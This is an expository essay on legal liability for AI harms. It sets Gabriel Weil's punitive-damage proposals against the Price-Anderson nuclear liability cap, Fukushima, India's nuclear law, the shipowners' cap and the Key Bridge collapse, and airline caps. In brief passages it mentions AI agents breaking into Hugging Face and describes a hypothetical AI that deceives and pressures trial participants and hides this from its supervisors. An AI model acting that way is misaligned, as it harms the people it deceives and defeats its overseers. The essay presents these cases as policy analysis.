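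A tax per barrel also charges careful and careless companies the same. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes this objection to taxing AI models by size in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Models of the same size can pose very different risks, so Weil would rather charge developers through lawsuits after something has gone wrong.

### Which AI harms are hard to trace

Lawsuits can do that job only if victims can tell whose system hurt them. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, expect that victims of AI harms generally can, unlike victims of climate change, whose losses come from everyone's emissions. The Hugging Face break-in mostly supports this, because it involved one developer, one victim and a detailed log. But Hugging Face learned whose agents had broken in only from OpenAI. A developer that kept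 worse records or was less willing to come forward might have remained unknown.

**Misuse by a user.** In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches a beginner to code well enough to break into a digital wallet and steal its contents. Few courts would make the developer pay merely because its model had been useful to a thief. To win a negligence claim, the wallet's owner would have to show that the developer had been careless and that care would have prevented the theft. Weil thinks many claims will fail on the second point, because nobody can trace the chain of causes through a model's inner workings.

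Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules of proof when those rules would shut out a class of deserving victims, as they did for asbestos. California's courts went further for DES, a pregnancy drug that harmed some of the daughters of women who took it. Decades later, the daughters could rarely identify which company had made the pills their mothers took, so the courts let them collect damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. This approach might not work well for AI, because the DES makers all sold the same drug, whereas a popular model with strong safeguards may be widely used but rarely for crime.

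**Open-weight models.** A developer that runs a model on its own computers can log what users do with it. Once it publishes the model for download, it usually cannot, and victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer can therefore expect to pay less in damages for the more dangerous kind of release. Suppose a hosted model would cause $100 million of expected harm and victims would win 80% of the time, while the same model in downloadable form would cause $300 million and they would win 10% of the time. The developer would expect to pay $80 million for the hosted model and $30 million for the downloadable one. Negligence law partly corrects this, because a court can treat the choice to publish as careless.

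**Harm across borders.** Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead. Even a simple case like this raises the questions of which country's courts should hear it and whose law applies. Tran also imagines a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. A patient who gets bad advice has a reasonably clear claim against the local company, but that company may well have less money than the American developer, whose responsibility is unsettled.

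**Many small losses.** If an AI agent wrongly charges a million people $200 each, hardly anyone will hire a lawyer. A class action can combine the claims, but only if people notice the charge and a court agrees that their cases are similar enough.

### Multiplying damages to make up for missing claims

If one victim in five wins, a court can make up for the other four by multiplying the winner's damages by five. The company then expects to pay 0.2 × 5h, which equals h. More generally, the right multiplier is 1/q. The court awards the amount above the actual harm as punitive damages. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. A company would also gain less by hiding evidence, since that lowers q and so raises the multiplier if the company is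 caught.

American courts have not adopted this rule. They generally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would seldom satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal treatment. Punitive damages of nine times the compensation bring the total to ten times the loss, which is enough only if at least one victim in ten wins. Weil mentions harms for which one victim in 10,000 might sue, and a court would then have to award $2 million for a $200 loss. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2007 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, and the multiplier comes very close to doing that.

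The company's assets also limit what multiplying damages can achieve. With a q of 0.2, the judgment for the accident in the running example would be $500 billion. A company with $100 billion in assets would lose everything if the victims won, but it would have lost everything without the multiplier too. Multiplying damages can help with frequent, modest harms, but it adds nothing when ordinary damages would already ruin the company.

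### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging developers for the risk of disasters too large for any company or insurer to pay for. The charge would come before such a disaster happens, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse.

In Weil's example, an AI system is running a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part and conceals this from its supervisors. One hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million altogether. The court finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

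Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for one plaintiff's share, S:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, here $2 billion. C_P is the plaintiff's own harm and C_T is the total harm that courts can compensate, so C_P / C_T is 1% in the example. E_P measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and E_A is the average across all the injuries. If the precautions would reduce that risk only half as much as the average, the participant's $20 million falls to $10 million. Without the last term, a developer might eliminate the small failures that lead to lawsuits without reducing the catastrophic risk.

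The $2 billion total gives the right incentive only if a near miss is certain. If the chance is one in ten, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, so the award would have to be $20 billion. The formula produces that figure if C_T is the harm expected at release, $1 million. But Weil suggests estimating C_T from the harm the system has actually done, which brings the award back to $2 billion. A $20 billion award would also raise the problem of limited assets again. Weil accepts that if developers can be confident there will be no near misses, they will take too much risk, and other policies will be needed.

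The scheme also works only if the victim is willing to sue. The Hugging Face break-in looks like a near miss, but its victim did not want to sue. The prospect of a large award might change a victim's mind. Weil suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that part of the money go to an AI safety fund, which may weaken that incentive.

One objection is that juries cannot reliably estimate the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil replies that a regulator has to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and must do so before a failure has revealed anything about the system. Juries could hear experts from both sides, and their errors would matter little if they were as often too high as too low. This is a fair answer to those who prefer regulation because they expect it to be more accurate, but a developer that faces only one such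 trial can't rely on errors averaging out. Changing the estimated probability from 0.2% to 0.02% would reduce the award from $2 billion to $200 million, and experts on AI risk disagree by more than a factor of ten.

Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from testing for dangers, because the results may later help a plaintiff. Weil would base N on what the developer knew or reasonably should have known, which would remove some of the advantage of not testing. A court would still have to work out what the missing tests would have found.

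The constitutional difficulty is more serious, because Weil's example awards punitive damages of 200 times the compensation for a harm that nobody suffered. This has some precedent. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than 500 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. Weil argues that punitive damages are justified whenever compensation alone deters too little, even without malice, and that a statute could address part of the due-process concern by warning developers in advance. But Weil does not expect courts to adopt this view on their own, and concedes that when legislatures rewrite liability law they almost always make it harder to sue. Ramakrishnan thinks the existing rule may cover more cases than Weil supposes, because a developer that defended a release by saying it could not reduce a known danger would risk punitive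 damages for recklessness.

Even a valid punitive award may be hard to collect. According to the reinsurer TransRe (2023), some states allow punitive damages but forbid companies to insure against them, so that the punishment falls on the wrongdoer. Weil would use punitive damages only for harm that a developer cannot insure, and leave the rest to ordinary damages. In those states, the developer would still have to pay the punitive damages from its own money. A small open-weight developer could not pay $2 billion, though OpenAI probably could.

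## Nuclear power: a liability cap joined to compulsory insurance

In September 1957, while the first full-scale American nuclear power station was still under construction, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The Act capped what the industry would owe for any one nuclear accident and required operators to carry insurance towards that amount. Congress has renewed it ever since, and Trout has proposed a similar arrangement for AI developers.

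### Why insurers and utilities held back

Congress had opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but few wanted to go first. Insurers had no long record of accidents from which to set prices, as they did for cars. They also had only a handful of possible customers, any one of which might cause a loss larger than all the premiums an insurer would ever collect. In 1956 insurance companies formed a pool, which became American Nuclear Insurers, to spread each reactor's risk over many firms. It offered $60 million of cover. No other American industry had ever obtained more than $15 million, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

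Even $60 million was less than 1% of the loss that government scientists feared. In March 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. General Electric and other suppliers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the business unless Congress limited their liability.

Unlike the judgment-proof companies in Shavell's model, these were reluctant to take the risk, probably because they had large, profitable businesses that they did not want to stake on an unproven one. (They also had every reason to sound reluctant while Congress was deciding how much to help them.)

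Under the 1957 Act, the operator's insurers would pay the first $60 million of an accident and the federal government the next $500 million. Nobody would owe anything beyond $560 million. Insurers therefore knew the most they could lose, and utilities and suppliers no longer faced ruin from a single lawsuit. Victims could count on the money being available, but the total was only 8% of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst-case scenario.

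Congress later replaced the government's share with money from the industry. From 1975 it required the operator of every large reactor to contribute up to $5 million per reactor after a serious accident at any of them. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, these contributions could total $400 million. Private insurance covered the other $160 million, so the government no longer owed anything for large reactors.

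| Year | Private insurance | Promised by all reactors | Federal government | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1982 | $160 million | $400 million | None | $560 million |
| 1988 | $200 million | $7.1 billion | None | $7.3 billion |
| 2025 | $500 million | $15.8 billion | None | $16.3 billion |

This benefited taxpayers well before it benefited victims. The cap stayed at $560 million for 25 years, while inflation cut its real value by about 70%. Congress raised the contribution to $63 million per reactor only in 1988, when it also tied later increases to consumer prices.

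### A $100 billion accident under today's rules

The NRC now requires $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident does more damage than that, operators owe an equal share of the excess for every large reactor in the country, up to $158,026,000 per reactor (Federal Register, 2023). If the money still looks insufficient, they owe up to 5% more per reactor. Apart from a small administrative charge, operators pay nothing towards this layer until an accident happens. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, 95 reactors take part, including a retired one in California.

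Suppose one reactor does $100 billion of damage to the public, as in the running example.

| Who pays | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| American Nuclear Insurers | One site policy | $0.5 billion |
| All 95 reactors | 95 × $158 million | $15.0 billion |
| All 95 reactors, surcharge | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Nobody named in advance | Remainder | $83.7 billion |

An international treaty fund would add about $57 million, which would barely reduce the remainder. If damage exceeds the cap, the President must send Congress an estimate of the damage and a plan for "full and prompt compensation" of all valid claims. Victims would then depend on Congress voting to pay, because the Act does not specify where the money would come from, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) points out.

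Victims would also have to wait for the money that operators do owe. No operator has to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, which limits the whole industry to about $2.3 billion a year and spreads the main assessment over seven annual payments. The limit protects the other utilities. Arceneaux and colleagues estimated that operators could afford between $20 million and $50 million per reactor each year, and that smaller companies and those with several reactors might struggle above that. If claims seem likely to exceed the cap, nobody may pay out more than 15% of the cap until a court has approved a plan for distributing the money. The plan must set money aside for people who fall ill later, a protection that asbestos victims got only through bankruptcy courts.

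The operator that caused the accident would owe $166 million per reactor, the same as every other operator. If we count only third-party claims, it therefore has less incentive to take care than any company in the earlier table of limited assets. The owners of the other 94 reactors would owe $15.6 billion in total, so they have good reason to watch how that operator runs its plant.

Reactors below 100 megawatts do not join the shared layer and still come under something close to the 1957 scheme. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would need at most $74 million of insurance for all six. The government would cover damage above that up to $560 million, the cap Congress chose in 1957.

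### One operator to claim from

A nuclear station has hundreds of suppliers, and lawyers for the victims of an accident would ordinarily sue as many as they could. Most countries with nuclear power prevent this through exclusive liability, which makes the operator the only party victims can sue. The United States gets a similar result indirectly. Victims may still sue a supplier, but the operator's insurance covers almost anyone who is legally responsible.

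Insurers prefer to have only the operator liable because they can sell a limited amount of cover. If every valve maker needed its own policy, less cover would be left for the operator, and an insurer might have to pay under several policies for one accident. The disadvantage is that a supplier whose faulty valve causes a disaster owes the public nothing, so the operator has to insist on good valves through its contracts and its own inspections.

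Investors still worry about being sued. Japan agreed in March 2026 to help fund small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, but its state-backed lenders feared they might be liable for an American meltdown, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026). American officials assured them verbally that they would not be, but by July nobody had put the promise into a legal document.

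Congress also made claims easier to win. Since 1966, the NRC has been able to declare a severe release of radiation an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Operators and insurers then give up their usual defences, which in effect makes liability strict. For example, they can't argue that they were careful, that the victim was careless, or that the victim sued too late (as long as the suit comes within three years of when the victim could have known of the injury and its cause).

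Victims still have to prove that the radiation caused their illness. This is often impossible for cancer, which is common anyway and may appear decades later. A presidential commission that studied the problem in 1990 rejected paying everyone exposed who later developed cancer, partly because the industry would then pay for many cancers it had not caused. It also considered partial payment based on the probability that the accident was responsible. Congress held hearings on the commission's report but took no further action.

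The system has had one substantial test. In March 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, though little radiation escaped. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left, and paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families. By the time the last lawsuits ended in 2003, insurers had paid $71 million, all of it from the $140 million layer of private insurance. About $42 million was compensation and $29 million was expenses, so compensation made up a larger share of the total than in the asbestos cases.

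The payments were quick partly because the claims were simple. The NRC decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the waiver of defences did not apply. About 2,000 people sued over radiation illness and lost for lack of proof. Outside an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, most federal courts treat the NRC's radiation limits as the standard of care, so in those courts an operator that kept within the limits has not been negligent.

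### The Duke Power ruling and the extension to 2065

People living near two planned Duke Power stations in the Carolinas challenged the cap in court, arguing that Congress could not take away their right to full compensation. To be allowed to sue, they had to show that the Act harmed them, and they persuaded the trial judge that Duke probably could not finish the reactors without the Act. The judge then struck down the cap.

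The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1978, with no justice dissenting from the result. It held that a cap was a rational way to encourage private nuclear power, and that $560 million was an acceptable figure because a larger accident was very unlikely and Congress had promised to act if one happened. The Court also considered that without the Act, victims could sue for all their losses, but the utility might be bankrupt and might deny that it was at fault. In exchange for that right, the Act gave victims an assured fund and made their claims easier to prove. The comparison is reasonable for an accident near the cap, but for the $100 billion accident, what victims would get in exchange depends almost entirely on what a future Congress would do.

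Under earlier renewals, Congress had to review the terms every ten or twenty years. In a draft, Arceneaux and colleagues recommended another ten-year extension so that Congress could consider changes in reactor technology and the number of plants closing down. In 2024 Congress instead extended the Act by forty years, to the end of 2065. The end date matters for new reactors, because those already covered keep their protection for as long as they operate.

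### What the cap is worth to the industry

No American accident has exceeded the private layer, so the cap has not yet reduced any victim's compensation. Operators still gain from the cap every year, because they do not have to insure against, or set money aside for, damage above it. Economists call this gain an implicit subsidy, and their estimates of its size differ enormously.

Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990) used the premiums insurers charged for the small private layer to estimate what cover for the largest accidents would cost. They put the subsidy at about $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and about $22 million under the higher cap of 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected the calculation and reduced the $22 million to about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at roughly $600,000, or less than 1%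 of the cost of electricity from a new reactor. For a large reactor, which generates about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, $22 million is just over a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour and $600,000 is less than a hundredth of a cent.

Apart from the correction, much of the uncertainty comes from the probability of a kind of accident that has never happened in the United States. If an accident causing damage L has annual probability p, and the cap is C, the expected annual loss above the cap is p(L − C). With L at $100 billion and C at $16.3 billion, that is p times $83.7 billion.

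One way to estimate p is to use engineers' models of what could fail in each plant. Arceneaux and colleagues give a 5% chance of core damage over ten years. That figure makes sense only for the whole fleet, and it works out to about 1 in 19,000 per reactor per year. If one in ten such accidents releases enough radiation to do $100 billion of damage, the expected loss above the cap is about $450,000 per reactor per year, close to the Congressional Budget Office's figure.

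Another way to estimate p is to count past accidents. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and have had two accidents on that scale, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. That gives a p of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and an expected loss of $8.4 million, nearly twenty times the estimate from the engineers' models. The count probably overstates the American risk, because it includes a Soviet design that no American utility would have been allowed to build. But the engineers' models can leave out accidents that nobody foresaw, and two accidents are too few to show which estimate is closer.

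The size of L is just as uncertain. In the applications that Arceneaux and colleagues reviewed, operators' estimates of the off-site economic costs of the worst accident at their plants ranged from $6 billion to $57 billion. At the low end of that range, the cap would not benefit operators.

An insurer would charge more than the expected loss, because somebody would have to keep $83.7 billion available for an accident that may never happen. If investors wanted 3% a year for taking that risk, they would charge $2.5 billion a year, or $26 million for each of the 95 reactors, even if they thought the accident almost impossible.

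All these figures also depend on what would happen without the Act. Limited liability would already protect an operator worth $20 billion from most of a $100 billion bill. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* notes that limited liability companies own some American reactors. Such a company may own little besides the plant, which an accident would ruin. If the alternative to the Act is limited liability alone, the cap is worth much less to operators, and the shared layer gives victims money they could not otherwise have collected. The larger estimates are appropriate if the alternative is that the industry must insure itself fully or shut down.

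### Whether insurance made reactors safer

American Nuclear Insurers tries to observe how careful its customers are and charge them accordingly. Its engineers inspect plants and send operators recommendations, according to Trout, who regards the nuclear system as a success and works for a company that insures AI. The insurer also gives each reactor a credit or surcharge based on its operating history, which includes radiation releases and dealings with regulators.

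The premiums are small, however. The average for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, roughly what a large reactor earns from a day's electricity. Size and location affect the premium most, and an existing plant can hardly change either. The insurers also put about three quarters of each premium into a reserve and return what is left after ten years, so the refund depends on claims across the whole industry. For 2008 they returned 70% of the total premium. A utility that spent $5 million on safety could not come close to recovering it from its liability insurer. Even the Fukushima accident did not change the premiums.

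Utilities have much more to lose from damage to their own plants. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what insurers paid for harm to the public, and the reactor never ran again. Insurers paid the owner $300 million under its property policy, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*. When a utility protects its reactor, it also protects people living nearby. By contrast, an AI developer's agent may break into another company's computers without damaging the developer's own equipment.

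The NRC responded by requiring insurance for site cleanup, now at least $1.06 billion. The only seller is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the utilities. A loss at one plant costs all the members money, so each has a direct interest in how carefully the others run their plants. NEIL also reinsures part of the insurance for harm to outsiders; in 2019 it carried 27% of the risk on American Nuclear Insurers' policies.

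NEIL requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded nine months after Three Mile Island. An INPO team that includes experienced staff from other plants inspects each plant about every two years. INPO grades the plant and tells the chief executives of the other utilities which plants did badly. The companies can be frank with each other because the reports stay confidential and they mostly do not compete for the same customers.

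Trout cites Joseph Rees's 1996 history of INPO for its most famous intervention, which forced out Philadelphia Electric's two top executives. The utility had ignored INPO's warnings, so INPO took them to the company's board and the NRC. But the NRC had already shut the company's Peach Bottom station in 1987, after learning that operators were sleeping in the control room. Each day of such a shutdown costs about as much as a year's liability premium. INPO's criticism carried more weight because everyone knew the NRC could shut down a plant.

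The safety record improved after 1979. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by 2000. But after Three Mile Island the NRC also required better control rooms, training and emergency plans, and stationed its own inspectors at every plant. The same reactors came under the stricter regulator, INPO and the insurers at the same time, so there are no reactors under only one of them to compare.

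The profit motive may also explain some of the improvement. From the late 1990s, many American reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power on the open market and lost money whenever a plant stopped. Catherine Hausman (2014) compared reactors before and after these sales, while the insurance rules stayed the same, and found no decline in safety and some signs of improvement.

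All three kinds of inspection can also miss the same problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid leaking for years had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. INPO probably deserves credit for the industry's record, and NEIL deserves some for making membership a condition of cover. The case for crediting the liability insurers is weaker, because they charge careful operators barely less and federal inspectors were looking at much the same things.

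### Fukushima, where liability had no limit

Japan's law made the operator strictly and exclusively liable, without a cap. It required only ¥120 billion of financial cover for a site such as Fukushima Daiichi, owned by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the plant's cooling and three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes. Private nuclear policies excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so the government paid the first ¥120 billion under a separate agreement.

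In December 2023 the Japanese government put the total cost at ¥23.4 trillion:

| Cost | ¥ trillion |
|---|---|
| Compensation | 9.2 |
| Dismantling the reactors | 8.0 |
| Decontaminating land | 4.0 |
| Storing the contaminated soil | 2.2 |

The damage, excluding the reactors, comes to ¥15.4 trillion, or roughly $100 billion at recent exchange rates. American estimates vary widely, partly because the yen has lost about half its value against the dollar since 2011 and partly because some include the cost of work on the site. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public, and Arceneaux and colleagues give more than $200 billion in 2011 dollars.

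TEPCO had far less money than that. A bankruptcy would have put its bondholders ahead of the victims and endangered Tokyo's electricity supply. The government instead created a public fund to finance compensation, and in 2012 it took control of the company. TEPCO and the other nuclear utilities are repaying the fund over decades, largely out of their customers' bills. Taxpayers pay the interest and the cost of storing contaminated soil. The government hopes to recover the cost of decontamination by selling its TEPCO shares at a profit. Existing shareholders kept their shares but lost most of their investment, and the bondholders lost nothing.

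American rules would cap liability at $47.8 billion for an accident at three reactors on one site, according to the Congressional Research Service. That would have covered about half of the damage to the public from the Fukushima accident. Japan's unlimited liability secured much less money in advance, although its government paid afterward.

Unlimited liability also failed to make TEPCO build a higher sea wall. In 2008 the company's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach almost 16 metres, far above the plant's defences, and managers asked for further study. Shareholders later sued the former executives on the company's behalf. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO ¥13.3 trillion, a sum no individual could pay. The Tokyo High Court overturned the judgment in June 2025, finding that the forecast had not been reliable enough to oblige them to stop the reactors,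 and the shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court. More liability might have changed nothing if the High Court is right that the executives lacked sufficient warning, but if the District Court is right, they had a warning and the threat of unlimited damages did not make them act on it.

Exclusive liability protected the firms that supplied the reactors. Several thousand people sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, but a Tokyo court dismissed the case in 2016 because only the operator could be liable.

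### India drops its exception for suppliers

India had refused to give suppliers that protection. In 1984 a gas leak killed thousands of people at a pesticide factory in Bhopal controlled by the American company Union Carbide, which settled for $470 million. Many Indians considered that far too little. India's 2010 nuclear liability law made the operator liable to victims but let it recover its payments from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident.

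This gave suppliers a reason to be careful, which American and Japanese law had removed. It also kept most of them out of India. American and French companies negotiated for years over large projects there without starting to build one, and they regularly named the liability law as an obstacle. They also disagreed with India about price, so the law was probably not the only obstacle.

In December 2025 India's parliament replaced the law with the SHANTI Act, which also lets private companies run nuclear plants. An operator can now recover money only from a supplier whose written contract allows it, or from a person who caused the accident deliberately. The operator of the largest kind of plant owes at most ₹30 billion (about $330 million) per accident. The government pays for damage above that, up to a total of about $400 million, which is 0.4% of the damage that Fukushima did to the public.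 An Indian operator that wants its supplier to share the risk will have to negotiate this with one of the few companies in the world that build large reactors.

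## Ships, aircraft and oil: liability caps tested by disasters

No American nuclear accident has done enough damage to reach the Price-Anderson cap. Shipowners, airlines and oil companies have also had caps, and some of their disasters caused damage far above them, so we can see who paid the rest.

### Shipowners and the Act of 1851

In 1840 the steamer *Lexington* burned on Long Island Sound with $18,000 in gold, silver and coin on board, and a court held the shipping company liable. Congress responded with the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851. According to Crowe (1979), in *Kinds of Losses Subject to Limitation*, the Act's stated purpose was to put American shipowners on an equal footing with those of England and other maritime nations, where shipowners' liability was already limited.

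The Act lets a shipowner limit what it owes for an accident to the value of the ship plus the voyage's earnings. Courts value the ship after the accident, so more damage to the ship means a lower cap. In 1871 the U.S. Supreme Court said that an owner whose ship was completely lost would apparently owe nothing. An old ship also has a lower cap than a new one, even though it may well be more likely to break down.

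The *Titanic*'s owner invoked the Act after the sinking in 1912. Claims for lives, injuries and cargo came to $16 million, and the company settled them for $664,000, or about 4% (Patel, 2025, *The Infamous "Titanic" Law and the Key Bridge Collapse*). In 1934 a fire on the liner *Morro Castle* killed about 123 people, and its owners tried to limit their liability to $20,000. Congress then added a separate minimum fund for deaths and injuries (The Transportation Lawyer, 2023). That minimum is now $420 per ton of the ship's size.

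A shipowner loses the cap unless it can prove that the fault behind the accident occurred without its "privity or knowledge". The Congressional Research Service's *The Baltimore Bridge Collapse and the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851* (2024) explains that courts generally expect the owner to have chosen a competent crew and fixed any defects it could have found with reasonable diligence. If the owner is a company, only the knowledge of managers senior enough to supervise the relevant part of the business counts.

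Courts reached different results when they applied this test to two collisions. In one, a fishing boat hit an oil platform because its captain, who had a spotless record, failed to keep a proper lookout. The court let the boat's owner limit its liability, even though the owner had no rule about when to switch on the radar's collision alarm. In the other, a freighter destroyed part of Florida's Sunshine Skyway Bridge in 1980, killing 35 people, and its owner lost the cap. Some of the crew had invalid licences, and the company had an unwritten policy of disobeying certain maritime rules.

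Courts still apply the cap in some cases. Holland & Knight (2024) describe a Texas court that limited claims to $18.9 million because a helmsman had carried out a correct order wrongly and the owner could not have known he would.

### The Baltimore bridge

On 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power as it left Baltimore and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six construction workers. Six days later its owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to clear them of liability or limit it to about $43.7 million.

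| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cap the companies asked for | $43.7 million |
| Settlement with the federal government, October 2024 | $102 million |
| Settlement with Maryland, May 2026 | $2.25 billion |
| Estimated cost of the new bridge | $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion |

The two settlements alone total 54 times the cap. The federal government had sought $103 million, mostly for clearing the channel, and recovered 99% of it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Reaches Settlement For Over $100m In Civil Lawsuit*. Maryland finalised its settlement about three weeks before a trial was due to start, so no court decided whether the cap applied.

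The companies had good reason to fear losing the cap. Federal investigators traced the blackout to a single loose wire and found the disaster entirely preventable, though they also blamed the shipbuilder, Hyundai Heavy Industries. Maryland argued that the owner should have fixed the ship's power problems before it sailed.

If a court had been equally likely to uphold or reject the cap, and would have awarded $5.2 billion without it, Maryland could have expected about $2.6 billion on average, which is not far from what it accepted. But the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026) gives another reason for the figure. The state had examined the companies' resources and insurance limits and concluded that it could not get more from them. The *Dali*'s liability insurer was one of twelve mutuals that together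 cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. These mutuals share large claims and jointly buy reinsurance, which at the time raised the cover for one accident to roughly $3 billion. Shipowners around the world therefore helped pay for the accident through their premiums.

Federal taxpayers will probably pay most of the remaining cost of the bridge. Congress agreed to fund the whole replacement, and any money Maryland recovers for reconstruction reduces the federal bill. The Maryland Transportation Authority (2025) raised its estimate from under $2 billion to between $4.3 billion and $5.2 billion. State officials were still defending a figure of about $5 billion in July 2026, according to WCBM's *Congressional tour puts spotlight on Key Bridge costs, timeline and funding* (2026). Some of that money is for a longer span and stronger pier protection, so the settlement covers a larger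 share of the damage than of the new bridge's cost.

Maryland also intends to sue Hyundai. It will keep the first $50 million it recovers and then split the rest equally with Grace Ocean and Synergy, according to WCBM's *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement* (2026). The two companies sued Hyundai themselves, but a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed their suit in August, and they have appealed.

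The families of the dead and the injured survivors have settled too. Many other outsiders will get nothing. On 25 August 2026 Judge James Bredar dismissed most of the remaining claims for lost income, according to *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* (Simpson, 2026). The claimants included dockworkers who had lost work, a sugar refiner, and a shipping line whose vessels could not reach their berth. Bredar relied on *Robins Dry Dock*, a 1927 Supreme Court decision that bars people from recovering purely financial losses caused by damage to someone else's property. Baltimore may still claim for a water main under the river, because it says it owned the pipe. All but ten of the original 54 claims had already been settled or dropped, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims*, so the ruling affected fairly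 few cases. Others with the same kind of loss may never have sued, since the rule is nearly a century old. The 1851 cap made no difference to either group, because the companies owed them nothing even without it.

Most other shipping nations calculate the cap from the ship's size, under a 1976 treaty and later amendments. For a ship as big as the *Dali*, the cap is roughly $60 million for property damage. That is more than the American cap, but Maryland would probably have recovered far less under the treaty, because it lifts the cap only if the owner meant to cause the loss, or was reckless and knew that the loss would probably result. How easily victims can break a cap may therefore matter more than its amount.

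Critics of the 1851 Act say it dates from a time when shipowners had neither modern corporations nor modern insurance to protect them. Its defenders reply that repeal would raise premiums and put American owners at a disadvantage. In 2010 the House voted to repeal the core of the Act, but the Senate never acted. The Lever's *Big Oil Could Help Shipowner Avoid Liability For Bridge Collapse* attributes the repeal's failure to lobbying by oil and shipping companies.

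### Airlines give up their cap

Airlines got a liability cap while the industry was still new. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 limited an airline's liability for a passenger's death or injury on an international flight to 125,000 gold francs, later equivalent to about $8,300. The court in *In Re Korean Air Lines Disaster of September 1, 1983* said the main aim was to help airlines attract capital. In return, passengers no longer had to prove negligence. The airline had to pay unless it could show it had taken all necessary measures to avoid the accident.

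Airline passengers are customers, so their case is only partly comparable to harm to outsiders. An airline loses bookings after a crash, and nervous passengers can choose another airline or buy life insurance.

| Year | Limit for a passenger's death or injury |
|---|---|
| 1929 | About $8,300 |
| 1955 | About $16,600 |
| 1966 | $75,000, on flights to, from or through the United States |
| 1999 | No limit |

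The United States considered the 1955 limit far too low and did not bring it into force for its own passengers in those years. In 1965 it gave notice that it would leave the Convention. Airlines serving American cities then agreed to accept a limit of $75,000 and to give up the defence that they had taken all necessary measures, and the United States stayed in.

Lawyers kept looking for ways around the cap, which did not apply if the airline had committed wilful misconduct or failed to give the passenger a proper ticket. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines jet that had strayed far off course, killing all 269 people aboard. Families argued that the cap was void because the warning about it on their relatives' tickets was in 8-point type, when the 1966 agreement required 10-point. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1989, but a jury later that year found that the crew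 had committed wilful misconduct, which removed the cap. The families had by then spent six years in court, and inflation had reduced the cap to less than a third of its 1966 value.

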